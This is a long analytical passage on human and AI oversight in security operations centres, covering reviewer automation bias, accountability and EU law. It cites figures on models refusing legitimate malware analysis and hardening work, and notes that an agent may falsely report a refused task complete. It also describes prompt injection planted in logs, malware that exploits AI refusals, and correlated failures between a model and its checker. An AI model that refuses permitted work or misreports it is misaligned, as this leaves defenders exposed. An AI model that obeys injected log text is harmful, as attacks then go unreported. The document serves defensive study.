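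What people are asked to review also affects whether they exercise judgement. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. The gap shows that the same users can engage with an agent's proposals when there is something substantial to judge. It doesn't prove that they are better at finding danger in plans, because some rejected plans were probably harmless but not what the user wanted. This supports the earlier case for setting careful limits rather than relying on hurried approvals.

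### Remedies and their evidence

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the machine's verdict has the most direct support. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance, and Bono's unaided analysts missed far fewer of the planted malicious emails. But reviewers then lose much of the time the machine would have saved. A SOC could hide the verdict in a random tenth of non-urgent cases and always show it in urgent ones, such as the file server case.

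Those hidden-verdict cases would also give analysts regular practice at working unaided. Bainbridge's argument supports such practice, but none of the trials above tested it. Parasuraman and Manzey found that simple practice doesn't remove complacency, so it may keep analysts able to find errors without making them look for any.

Reserving time for each decision slows responses. In the earlier queue model, if one reviewer receives three requests an hour and spends 15 minutes on each instead of ten, the mean time to an answer rises from 20 minutes to an hour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes slow, deliberate thinking among possible remedies for automation bias, but a reviewer may not use the extra five minutes to think about the request. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests asking short questions at high-stakes moments, such as what assumption an approval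 rests on. Before isolating the file server, an analyst might have to name the planned change that could explain the transfer and confirm that it isn't on the schedule.

According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone, but can otherwise increase it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

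A link to the original evidence probably helps a reviewer more than a persuasive written explanation. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts distrusted the assistant's written summaries of lookups, even when they were correct, but were much more willing to use the assistant once it attached screenshots of the original pages. The comparison is limited because only three tickets predated the change, and wider use doesn't show that analysts' judgement improved. But a screenshot does let an analyst check a fact without repeating the search.

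Planted test cases are a well-established way to measure reviewers' judgement. Bono and Anthropic both used them to reveal errors that approval rates would hide. It is less certain that they also keep reviewers alert, although a reviewer who expects a test has a reason to check requests carefully. In a SOC, approving a planted request must not isolate a real server. The tests should include false "harmless" verdicts as well as requests for unnecessary containment.

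### Measuring whether review works

A SOC needs to know how often a reviewer approves wrong recommendations and how often the same reviewer approves right ones. Planted errors give the first figure. Later investigation of real cases, or staged attacks, can give the second. The difference between them is a simple measure of judgement:

judgement gap = share of right recommendations approved − share of wrong recommendations approved

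Suppose a SOC plants 20 unnecessary containment requests over a month.

| | Right recommendations approved | Planted errors approved | Planted errors caught | Judgement gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 97% | 18 of 20 (90%) | 10% | 7 points |
| Reviewer B | 95% | 4 of 20 (20%) | 80% | 75 points |

The two reviewers look almost the same on correct recommendations, which make up most of their work, but only Reviewer B offers much protection against wrong ones. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 tests could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 56 to 94 per cent, so a SOC should combine several months of results before judging an individual.

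Even a good reviewer is worth having only for some actions. Suppose the software requests 200 containments, 180 of them justified and 20 wrongful. Reviewer B prevents 16 wrongful containments but refuses 9 justified ones. At the earlier costs for production databases, these decisions save $3.2 million in disruption and allow $450,000 of damage. For laptops, they save only $32,000 and allow the same damage, so the SOC should let the software isolate laptops without asking.

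The gap can also hide a change in how readily people agree. In Bono's trial, the gap for "harmless" verdicts was 48 points among unaided analysts and 40 among those who saw the agent's answer. Analysts who saw the verdict agreed with it more often whether it was right or wrong, so the gap fell only modestly while the share of malicious emails they missed nearly tripled. A SOC should therefore set a separate limit on the share of planted errors that reviewers may miss.

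Anthropic's testers approved about 95 per cent of the dangerous commands that came after 50 or more requests. Ordinary users approve 97 per cent of all requests, most of them probably safe. The comparison is rough because the two groups differ, but if reviewers approve wrong recommendations nearly as often as right ones, their review adds a delay and a record of who approved, with almost no protection.

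## When attackers or shared errors steer the response

A SOC chooses which mistakes its reviewers face when it plants test errors, but in a real attack the attacker chooses them. Ghanem writes that a user of ordinary automation dismisses a bad recommendation, whereas an opponent who finds a mistake in a defence uses it again.

An error rate measured in ordinary situations can understate how often software fails under attack. Suppose software wrongly isolates a healthy machine in one of every 1,000 ordinary situations. An attacker who learns which situation causes the error can recreate it at will, and the software will then be wrong nearly every time. The attacker may want the software to cut off something healthy, miss a theft, or gradually change what it treats as normal.

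### Provoking the defence

Attackers can trigger automatic blocking to shut out legitimate users, a risk known long before AI made the decisions. *Internet Protocol Black Holes*, a 2005 paper, describes forging traffic so that an internet provider's defences blacklist the victim. MITRE, a US research organisation that catalogues attack methods, lists deliberately locking people out of their accounts as an attack pattern. According to a US government security standard quoted in Wazuh's *Active Response*, automatic lockouts are usually temporary because of this danger.

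The best-documented real case concerns Tor, a network of volunteer-run servers, called relays, that hides who is visiting a website. In October 2024, someone sent connection requests with forged sender addresses, so that Tor relays seemed to be probing strangers' computers. *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024) reports that this set off automated abuse complaints to the companies hosting the relays, and that some of these companies cut the relays off, so the attacker did not have to break into any relays to disrupt them.

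According to the Tor Project's post, only a few relays went offline and users noticed nothing. OCCRP's *Unknown Hackers Attacked the Darknet During U.S. Election* (2024) reports that 50 to 150 relays, out of thousands, went offline and that some users lost access. Investigators found the source and shut it down on 7 November, though relay operators reported more forged traffic afterwards. One operator wrote that one hosting company had asked questions first, while another had closed the relay without asking any.

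*Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) tested whether an attacker could provoke an AI-driven defence in a similar way, as described in CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026). Enriquez built a small network with 18 user accounts and imitated an intruder working through several of them until Microsoft's Defender detected an attack with high confidence. Defender then disabled all 18 accounts, including the local domain administrator's, locking everyone out of the domain.

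Defender may have judged the individual accounts reasonably, since the simulated intruder was using several of them. The harm came from disabling every account at once. One test on a tiny network doesn't show how easily this would work in a large company, and Microsoft declined to comment. Excluding administrators' accounts from automatic containment would keep them working, but an account that Defender can't disable is more useful to an intruder who steals it. A separate emergency account that nobody uses for daily work probably carries less risk.

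Forged alerts also undermine the break-even formula. In the earlier example, nine of ten alerts with a confidence of 0.9 were real, which was enough to justify isolating production databases. If an attacker adds ten forged alerts with the same score, only nine of 20, or 45 per cent, are real. That is below the 80 per cent threshold for isolating databases but above the 4 per cent threshold for laptops. The machines whose disconnection would do the most damage are also the ones an attacker would most like disconnected, so past accuracy is a weak reason to let software isolate them on its own.

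### Making an attack look harmless

Attackers can write part of a log, because it may record the web address they request or the username they try. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) therefore recommends treating logs as untrusted input whenever a language model reads them. Otherwise the model may follow an attacker's text as if it came from the SOC, a problem known as prompt injection.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, generated logs of 120 attacks for each test, added misleading text to one field of each, and gave them to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The table shows how often the text succeeded without a defence and with one that marked log text as untrusted and limited the model to a few fixed answers.

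| Attacker's text | Labelling the event | Summarising it | Recommending a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order to the model | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 9% → 1% |
| False claim of authority | 68% → 33% | 49% → 24% | 34% → 20% |
| Imitation of the log's own structure | 17% → 16% | 96% → 38% | 39% → 10% |

Limiting the answers a model can give helps only partly, because the model has already read the false claim before it picks one. When the model had to choose a label, just marking the log text as untrusted worked better against false claims of authority, cutting the attack success rate from 68 to 15 per cent.

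The summaries are the most worrying result. In the undefended test where manipulation succeeded 96 per cent of the time, the model left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. It never explicitly labelled an attack harmless, so a SOC that searched the summaries for wrong "benign" labels would have found none.

These percentages come from one older model and invented logs, and the attacker could not adjust the text after seeing a result. Canale's newer models ignored almost all fixed instructions but did worse against an attacker who adapted. The figures will soon be out of date, so a SOC has to test the model it actually uses. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simple simulator from earlier research, which predicted that direct orders would make an undefended model mislabel 92 per cent of attacks, but the real model mislabelled none.

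Malware authors have begun trying prompt injection against AI analysis outside the laboratory. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early sample that looked like an experiment and failed against some models. A year later, *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* (Mascellino, 2026) reported the method in malware linked to North Korea. By October 2026, *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) was surveying a range of attempts to defeat AI analysis. Such malware shows intent, but not how many SOCs it has deceived.

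Some malware is written to make AI models refuse to analyse it. ESET's *GuardBreaker* describes a comment placed in malicious code to trigger an AI scanner's safety rules, and Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) covers a similar trick. Models can also refuse honest defenders, as Hugging Face's investigators found. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), models refused 34 per cent of requests to analyse malware and 44 per cent of requests to make a system more secure. A person can rephrase a refused request, but an agent may report the task complete and leave the machine exposed. A SOC should treat a refusal as an open alert, although an attacker could then fill the review queue with files that cause refusals.

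### Shifting what counts as normal

Many detectors learn each machine's usual behaviour and raise an alert when it changes. Suppose the file server's detector raises an alert if outgoing data exceeds twice the previous month's average. Traffic that grows by 50 per cent a month triggers no alert, yet after six months the server is sending about 11 times as much data as before.

A growing business could produce the same curve, so the detector can't treat growth alone as theft. It can also compare the traffic with a fixed reference from a year earlier and send the difference to the server's owner to explain. Ghanem would let the accountable owner decide whether to retrain a detector on new data, after someone independent has tested the new version on data kept out of training.

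There seems to be no well-documented case of an attacker gradually retraining a working SOC's detector. Such attacks may be rare, or successful ones may go unnoticed. The closest evidence concerns other kinds of model. Ghanem cites an experiment in which a few crafted files in the training data steered a programming assistant towards insecure code.

An attacker can also change what people treat as normal. *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary* (2004) describes a "nuisance" adversary who continually sets off alarms but does no other damage, so that administrators learn to ignore the alarms or switch them off before the real attack.

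### Why a second model is an imperfect check

An obvious safeguard is to have a second AI model check the first. This works well if the two make different mistakes. Ghanem gives a formula for the chance that an error passes both, adapted from research in the 1980s on independently written programs:

chance of passing both = (average of b × average of t) + Cov(b, t)

For a given case, b is the chance that the first model makes an error and t is the chance that the second fails to catch it. Their covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive when cases that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Ghanem developed the formula for models that write and check software, but it applies equally to a model that closes alerts and another that reviews the closures.

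Suppose the first model errs in 5 per cent of cases and the second misses 10 per cent of errors. If they fail independently, 0.5 per cent of cases contain an error that passes both. Now suppose that one case in ten is hard, and that the first model makes all its errors on the hard ones:

| | Share of cases | First model errs | Second model misses an error | Error passes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
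| Easy cases | 90% | 0% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Hard cases | 10% | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| All cases | 100% | 5% | 10% | 3% |

The average error rates are the same as before, but six times as many errors get past both models (3% instead of 0.5%). Ghanem calls this multiple the coincident-failure ratio. The covariance is the difference between the two rates, 2.5 percentage points. In 10,000 alerts, a SOC that assumed independence would expect 50 errors to pass both models, but 300 would.

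An attacker who can work out which cases are hard will send only those, and the share that passes both models will rise from 3 to 30 per cent. Both models would still score well on a test with ordinary cases, because neither has changed.

The ratio of 6 is an illustration. Nobody has yet measured the ratio across all the security roles Ghanem discusses (building, defending and testing systems). Ghanem hypothesizes that such models fail together, and research on other tasks supports this. In one study that Ghanem cites, combining five models' programs by majority vote brought less than half the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. A second opinion is still worth having when it isn't independent. In another study, a vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131.

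Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim, testing 15 models from five families. Using one simple method to read the models' internal activity, they found a correlation between two models' errors of 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. This correlation can be converted into Ghanem's ratio. With error rates of 5 and 10 per cent, an error would get through in 2.9 per cent of cases at a correlation of 0.36 and in 2.2 per cent at 0.26, giving ratios of about 5.7 and 4.4. The claims were general ones, such as which of two numbers is larger, so the conversion only shows that a ratio near 6 is plausible.

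Choosing a second model from another family made little difference to how often both models accepted a false claim. Pairs from the same family jointly accepted 9.8 per cent of false claims, compared with 8.9 per cent for pairs from different families. With another method of reading the models, pairs from different families did slightly worse. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, mostly because some models were far more accurate than others. A SOC choosing a second model should therefore give more weight to its accuracy than to its family.

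Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 91 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98 per cent of questions, but voting could not identify which one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so agreement among better models may reveal less about their remaining mistakes.

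### What each remedy covers

| Remedy | Faults it covers | Faults it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Models of different origin | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Mistakes learned from the same public data, and false evidence that both models read |
| Fixed rules | Known signs of attack, whatever text surrounds them | New attacks and forged signs |
| Formal checks | Actions that break a precisely stated limit | A badly chosen limit |
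| Independent data sources | Forgery of one log or service | An attacker who controls several sources |
| Limits on the number of actions | Mass containment | Harm within the limit, and real attacks beyond it |
| People who judge first | Machine errors that people don't share | Errors people do share, and attacks too fast for review |

Fixed rules are the best defence against text meant to persuade a model, because they don't interpret it. Schneier on Security notes that ordinary pattern matching and behavioural rules still catch the spyware designed to deter AI analysts. Fixed rules do much less against forged evidence. The complaints against Tor were automated, and a rule triggered by an address will also be triggered by a forged one.

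A formal check goes further than a test because it proves mathematically that software obeys a stated rule. For instance, engineers could prove that the response software never isolates both servers running the same service. But they can't prove that a particular data transfer is theft, because no exact rule separates theft from an unusual backup.

Guarding against forged evidence requires a second source that the attacker doesn't control. *On The Vulnerability of Anti-Malware Solutions to DNS Attacks* (2021) tested security products that look up files in an online database to learn whether they are malicious. By forging the replies, the researchers made one product report harmless files as malicious and another overlook malware that it had previously deleted. Another product using the same database would have given the same wrong answer. The earlier envelope required two independent detectors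 to agree before isolating a laptop, but detectors that read the same log are not independent, because one forged log could mislead both. For the file server, the network equipment's own count of outgoing data would be a better second source than another model reading the server's log.

A limit on automatic actions restricts the damage even if every detector is wrong. A limit of five accounts a day would have left 13 of Enriquez's 18 accounts working. The attacker may still influence which five are disabled, so the limit also needs a list of protected accounts. An attacker can also use up the limit with false alarms before starting the real attack. The software then has to page an analyst, which brings back the 34-minute wait during the real attack, when delay does the most harm.

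People's errors stay separate from the machine's when they judge before seeing its answer. Suppose an analyst misses 20 per cent of errors, twice as many as the second model, but independently of the first. An error then passes both the first model and the analyst in only 1 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent when the second model does the checking. If the analyst reads the first model's verdict beforehand and the ratio rises to 3, this advantage disappears. Bono's trial with planted verdicts suggests this is a real risk.

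### Are people any more independent?

People make the same mistakes as one another too. In a classic experiment that Ghanem cites, people independently wrote 27 programs to the same specification, and the programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. People are also easy to deceive, as successful phishing emails show. Heiding (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by now an old model, detected 97 per cent of phishing emails with no false alarms, which is better than many analysts would do.

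An automated defence can confuse an organisation's own analysts when nobody is trying to deceive them. CSO Online describes an incident that Enriquez saw in 2025, in which an employee entered a password on a fake website. Defender automatically disabled the account and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts didn't realise that Defender had done this, so they mistook the restrictions for a spreading intrusion and called in senior managers.

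Ghanem accepts most of this objection. The argument for human review depends on people failing on different cases from the machine, which they can do even if they are less accurate overall. Some evidence suggests that they do. Small changes to an image that reliably fool a classifier affect people much less, and only when they have very little time to look. Ghanem would still measure this independence for each pairing of reviewer and machine, and again whenever the model changes. The test cases have to stay secret and change regularly, because an attacker who knew them could prepare for them.

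The analyst's most useful advantage may be access to other evidence, which they might get by phoning the team that runs the file server. Even a skilled analyst may reach the same wrong conclusion as the model if they read only the same misleading log.

### When every check reads the same input

*How Frontier AI Reshapes System-Level Security Risk Dynamics in Critical Infrastructure* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that helps run an electricity grid. An attacker corrupts one of the documents the assistant consults, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but sounds plausible. The operator, tired and short of time, accepts the recommendation because it seems to follow procedure. Other tools then reuse the same false information, which makes the mistake harder to find and undo.

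The same could happen with the file server. The thief leaves misleading text in the log, and the first model labels the transfer a routine backup. A second model from another company reads the same log and agrees. The analyst sees a short summary with two matching verdicts and closes the alert. The SOC's records show three checks, but all three relied on text the thief wrote. Layered review fails when one manipulated input can mislead the detector, the reviewer and the person who relies on their summary.

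## Who is accountable for an action no one approved at the time

When a forged log leads software to isolate a healthy server, someone has to answer for the outage, even though nobody approved the action. Yazdinejad and colleagues argue that existing rules give no clear answer. Their "governance latency gap" opens when a system can operate safely only by acting faster than the human judgement, authorisation and accountability procedures that regulation relies on. In their view, machine-speed defence breaks four assumptions behind those procedures:

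- A person makes an accountable decision.
- People carry out any escalation.
- People can see the reasons for a decision while it is happening.
- Responsibility stays within one country's territory.

The gap is narrower today than this list suggests. It doesn't cover fixed scripts or software that waits for confirmation, because a person has chosen the response. Yazdinejad and colleagues also describe fully agentic defence as largely conceptual or at an early stage.

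### Does permission in advance count as a decision?

After an incident, a regulator may ask who isolated part of a network and find that no person did so at the time. Yazdinejad and colleagues think responsibility then spreads across the system's designers, its vendor, its operators and the owner of the infrastructure.

Other automatic safety systems also act without anyone approving each action. The European Commission's examples of AI safety components in regulated products include one that shuts down equipment when it detects dangerous gas and one that prevents train collisions. EU law regulates how companies design and test such systems before selling them.

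Automated responses are harder to authorise in advance for cyber attacks than for gas leaks. A sensor can measure gas, but an attacker can forge the evidence of a theft. Disconnecting a server can also do serious harm, whereas shutting down leaking equipment usually makes it safer. Cyber defence therefore needs tighter limits and better evidence, but the person who sets those limits can still answer for them.

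Yazdinejad and colleagues propose that operators document an action envelope and trace every action to an authorised policy. This places the accountable decision before the action. A person therefore still decides what the system may do, even when it acts too fast for anyone to approve each action at the time.

Some judgements are hard to make in advance. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) discuss the law of armed conflict, which requires forces to spare civilians and keep harm proportionate. Those principles rely on human reasoning, so it is unclear how to ensure compliance when no person is applying them at the time. But the researchers, who work at the US Army's cyber institute, also cite evidence that a person in the loop isn't always necessary, and suggest that machines may avoid some mistakes people make under stress.

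One person, such as Ghanem's accountable owner, can answer for the whole arrangement even when others are at fault. Suppose the software isolates the file server during an approved backup. The owner is at fault if the permission didn't account for planned backups, but the operations team is at fault if it forgot to put this one on the schedule. If the software failed to apply a correct entry, the vendor may be at fault. A supervisor who noticed the mistake and left the server offline is responsible for the extra delay.

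Companies should settle these roles before an incident. *Governing at Machine Speed* describes a US lawsuit, Mobley v. Workday, over claims that AI software for screening job applicants discriminated by age, race and disability. Workday argued that it only provided software, while employers assumed it was handling compliance. A SOC and its vendor could easily have the same argument over a system that was wrongly isolated.

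### Escalating and explaining

Escalation can mean asking someone for permission or warning people the action will affect. An envelope can replace many requests for permission with thresholds, but warnings are harder to replace. Yazdinejad and colleagues point out that automatic blocking may disrupt another company before anyone there hears about it. The software could send a warning in the same second, but the other company's staff would still need minutes to respond. Human escalation is too slow in this case, so companies that depend on each other have to agree beforehand on what each may block.

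Speed is less of a problem for explanations, which can come after the action even when a person takes it. People can't follow a machine's reasoning within milliseconds, so investigators have to reconstruct it later from logs and the state of the model. When an analyst isolates a server at two in the morning, managers and regulators also learn the reasons later, from the analyst's notes. But a later review can't stop an action in progress, so it doesn't replace the ability to halt or reverse one.

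### What European law requires

Under *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a "high-risk" system must enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, monitor it and interpret its output correctly. These people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse the output, and stop the system safely.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, and Sharma and Pursiainen note that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. Article 14 requires prior confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two people must verify a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities. The legislators evidently chose not to require advance approval for other systems.

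Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If that duty has taken effect, assigning oversight of such a system to someone who has no power to intervene would breach the Act.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, including critical infrastructure. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Security vendors often replace their models, so when the duties begin for a particular product could depend on what counts as a significant change.

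Most automatic containment will probably remain outside these duties even then. AI in critical infrastructure is high-risk only if it is a safety component, and Recital 55, part of the Act's introductory explanation, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply this exclusion even to a decoy system that identifies and neutralises threats in real time. They also limit the infrastructure category to organisations that a member state has formally identified as critical, so an ordinary company's file server would not qualify.

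For an electricity company, the line between high-risk software and other software is much finer. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, contrasts two of the Commission's examples. Software that monitors a grid's networks for cyberattacks is not high-risk, but software that monitors grid stability by looking for anomalies in operating data is. A product that did both would no longer serve solely cybersecurity.

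The exemption may also be less secure than the draft guidelines suggest. The guidelines, dated May 2026, are not binding, and in July legislators added a paragraph that counts AI systems as safety components if their failure would endanger health and safety (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Defence software that can cut off a substation might meet that test, whatever its purpose. A recital helps courts interpret the law but can't override an article, so operators of dangerous equipment can't be sure the exemption covers them.

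The AI Act already requires any organisation in the EU that runs a SOC with AI to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, although the organisation need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

For many security teams, the NIS2 directive matters more. It applies through national laws to many medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. As adopted in 2022, it sets these deadlines for reporting a significant incident:

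| Report | Deadline | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware of the incident | Whether someone may have caused it maliciously, and whether it could affect other countries |
| Incident notification | 72 hours after becoming aware of it | A first assessment of severity and impact |
| Final report | One month after the notification | The likely cause, the response and any effects across borders |

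NIS2 defines an incident by its effect on data or services, not by who caused it. A wrongful containment that severely disrupts a service may therefore be reportable, even though the company's own software caused it. The directive also requires senior management to approve and oversee security measures, and managers can be liable for failures, so a board can't leave automatic containment entirely to the SOC.

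### American rules and official advice

The US Department of Defense's binding internal policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires that they be designed to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. But the version issued in January 2023 excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so it doesn't govern a military system that isolates computers on its own.

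Dotterrer and colleagues find a wider gap in US policy. Recent executive orders encouraged the use of AI in cyber defence but produced no new policies, laws or authorities for using it in cyber operations. Banking has a similar gap. According to Guda and colleagues, US regulators revised their guidance in April 2026 on banks' management of model risk but excluded generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing.

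Other official material is advisory. The US standards agency NIST publishes voluntary frameworks for AI risk and cybersecurity. In December 2025 it released a preliminary draft that applies its cybersecurity framework to AI, including AI used for cyber defence. That month, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and other partners published principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. They recommend that organisations maintain human oversight, build in failsafes and include AI in their incident response plans.

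Voluntary international standards add engineering detail. Sharma and Pursiainen describe one standard that covers whether people can observe an AI system, take control of it and verify that control will pass to them. Another covers placing non-AI safety functions around equipment that AI controls.

| Rule or guidance | Legal force | Does it cover automatic containment? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, human oversight | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Only if the system is high-risk |
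| AI Act, staff understanding of AI | Binding now | Yes, if the software uses AI |
| NIS2 | Binding now through national laws | Yes, in the organisations it covers |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the US Department of Defense | No |
| NIST frameworks, CISA's principles, international standards | Voluntary | Yes, where an organisation adopts them |

Dotterrer and colleagues explain that binding rules are slow to arrive because regulators need experience from real use to set sensible limits, but organisations delay using systems they don't trust. Rules written without that experience may be too strict or too permissive. Detailed records of automatic actions could supply some of the missing evidence.

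### The record of an automatic action

Yazdinejad and colleagues want a record that links the event, the information the software received, its assessment and its action. The record should identify the versions of the model and policy in use and be cryptographically protected against later changes. An outside reviewer must be able to reconstruct the decision, so logs that only help the company's engineers fix faults are not enough.

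Guda and colleagues found two weaknesses in their system for checking the identities of credit applicants. The system logged when agents used tools, but nobody could match the log entries to the applications affected. The agents also consulted an outdated policy, which made them demand extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. Internal audit, not simulated attacks, uncovered both problems.

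Their remedy is to give each case a single identifier and record what passes between agents as well as what each model does. In a SOC, the same identifier would connect the detector's alert, the triage model's verdict and the command that isolates the server.

Suppose software isolates the file server at night, and the company later learns that the transfer was an approved backup to a new supplier. The record, with invented values, might look like this:

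| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | 4471 |
| Rule and model in force | Server isolation rule, version 7; triage model, June release |
| Evidence seen | Unusual traffic to a new address from 02:00; schedule of planned changes, last updated 26 hours earlier |
| Confidence | 0.93, with a required minimum of 0.90 |
| Permission's owner | Head of IT operations |
| Action | Isolate the file server, ordered at 02:06 |
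| Technical result | Server offline at 02:09; customer service unavailable |
| Reversal | On-call analyst reconnected the server at 02:49 |

An investigator first compares the action with version 7 of the rule. That version required a confidence of 0.90 and set no limit on the age of the schedule, so the software acted within its permission. The operations team had added the backup to the schedule ten hours before the transfer, but the software was using an older copy.

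The investigator then checks the rule's history. Four days earlier, the head of IT operations had approved version 8, which required a schedule less than an hour old. Under that version, the software would have paged an analyst instead of isolating the server. The owner had therefore corrected the weakness, but nobody had installed the new version. The investigator must next find out who should have installed it and why the owner was not warned that version 7 was still running.

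Without the version number, the investigator would probably have compared the action with version 8 and blamed the software for breaking a limit it had never received. The technical result shows that the command worked, and the times show that the outage lasted 40 minutes. In a real theft, a record of the command alone would not show whether the server went offline.

The record should also identify the account the software used. Guda and colleagues found that agents often had accounts with far more access than their tasks required, because the company had designed its access system for employees with defined jobs. A SOC might authorise an agent to isolate only laptops but give it an account that can also isolate servers, and an auditor who read only the written permission would miss that risk.

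Even a complete record can't show that a permission was sensible. If version 8 had also allowed a day-old schedule, the investigator could have traced every step and found that the owner had approved a bad rule.

### Can the named owner stop the software?

Survey evidence on this question is thin. *Governing at Machine Speed* cites several surveys, most of them from organisations with a commercial interest in AI governance, but doesn't state who funded them.

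| Who is behind the survey | Finding |
|---|---|
| Schellman, which sells compliance audits | 42 per cent of organisations give authority over AI governance to one role, usually the chief information officer, who often can't halt a deployment |
| The Cloud Security Alliance and Token Security, which sells security for AI agents | Organisations report 82 per cent confidence in governing their agents, but only 47.1 per cent of agents have active monitoring |
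| The consulting firm EY and the AIUC-1 Consortium, which promotes a standard for AI agents | 38 per cent of organisations monitor AI traffic from end to end, and 17 per cent monitor interactions between agents |
| An "annual survey" with no named sponsor | Half of organisations could not produce a complete record of AI access within one business day |

Schellman's finding that named owners "often" lack the power to stop a deployment is the most relevant, but it doesn't include a figure for how many. Blocking the launch of a new AI product is also different from stopping security software that is already disconnecting computers at night.

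The monitoring figure is unreliable because *Governing at Machine Speed* reports in one place that 47.1 per cent of agents have active monitoring and in another that the same share lack it. Comparing it with the 82 per cent confidence figure is weak in any case, because the confidence figure measures organisations' opinions, while the monitoring figure is a share of agents.

The finding about slow records is more useful for a SOC, because a company that needs more than a day to find out what its software did could struggle to give an accurate early warning under NIS2.

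*Governing at Machine Speed* also cites a 2024 review by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that only 5 of 20 federal agencies supplied comprehensive data about each of their uses of AI. An official can't stop software that the agency doesn't know it is using, though the review didn't test whether anyone could halt a system.

A drill would give a SOC better evidence about its own arrangements. At a random hour, someone asks the named owner to stop automatic isolation and measures how long it takes. If it takes 45 minutes because only the vendor can access the control, faulty software would isolate another 90 laptops at the earlier rate of two a minute. A strict daily limit can make up for an owner who is slow to intervene, but only for the harm it covers.

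### Harm outside the organisation

The owner of an envelope of pre-approved actions can accept the loss of their own company's laptops, but cannot accept an outage on another company's behalf. Advance permission is therefore weakest as a source of authority when the action harms outsiders.

The break-even formula can hide this problem if a company counts only its own losses. Suppose an attack would do $50,000 of extra damage while the software waited for a person's approval, and mistakenly blocking an address would cost the company $1,000. Under the formula, the software can block the address automatically when the probability of an attack is above 2 per cent. If the block would also cost other businesses using that address $49,000, the threshold rises to 50 per cent, so a company that ignored their losses would block the address far too readily.

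Yazdinejad and colleagues warn that isolating a substation in one country may disrupt its neighbour's grid, and that the neighbour may see the disruption as hostile. International norms for cyberspace mostly concern deliberate acts by states, but many automatic defences will belong to private companies, and their effects abroad may be unintended.

Yazdinejad and colleagues find no international framework that fills this gap. The G7 and the OECD have principles for trustworthy AI but don't set operational limits on defensive software. UN discussions offer more guidance on cooperation between states but don't specify how much autonomy a private defence system may have. The researchers recommend automatic warnings to neighbouring operators, shared standards for envelopes and records, and communication channels agreed in advance. They would judge these measures partly by how quickly warnings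 arrive and whether both sides understand them the same way.

The grid operator is still responsible in its own country, where a regulator can demand its records. It is usually much easier to establish who ran a defence system than who launched an attack. But the neighbouring operator doesn't have those records during the outage and had no say in what the software was permitted to do. An immediate warning would tell it what is happening, and an earlier agreement could give it some control over which actions the software may take.

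If no agreement exists, the software should escalate actions that could affect outsiders. In an emergency that leaves no time to ask, the company may still have to act, but its own manager's approval doesn't show that the neighbour consented.

### When accountability fails

Accountability fails when the person named as responsible lacks the information, time or power to change what the software does. Suppose the head of IT operations is responsible for the software's permission to isolate servers but receives reports only on attacks stopped, not on wrongful isolations. The head has five minutes a month to review the permission, and only the vendor can change the rule, which takes two weeks. An auditor who checks only that every record names a responsible person will find nothing wrong, even though that person can be blamed for the next wrongful isolation and has no practical way to prevent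 it.
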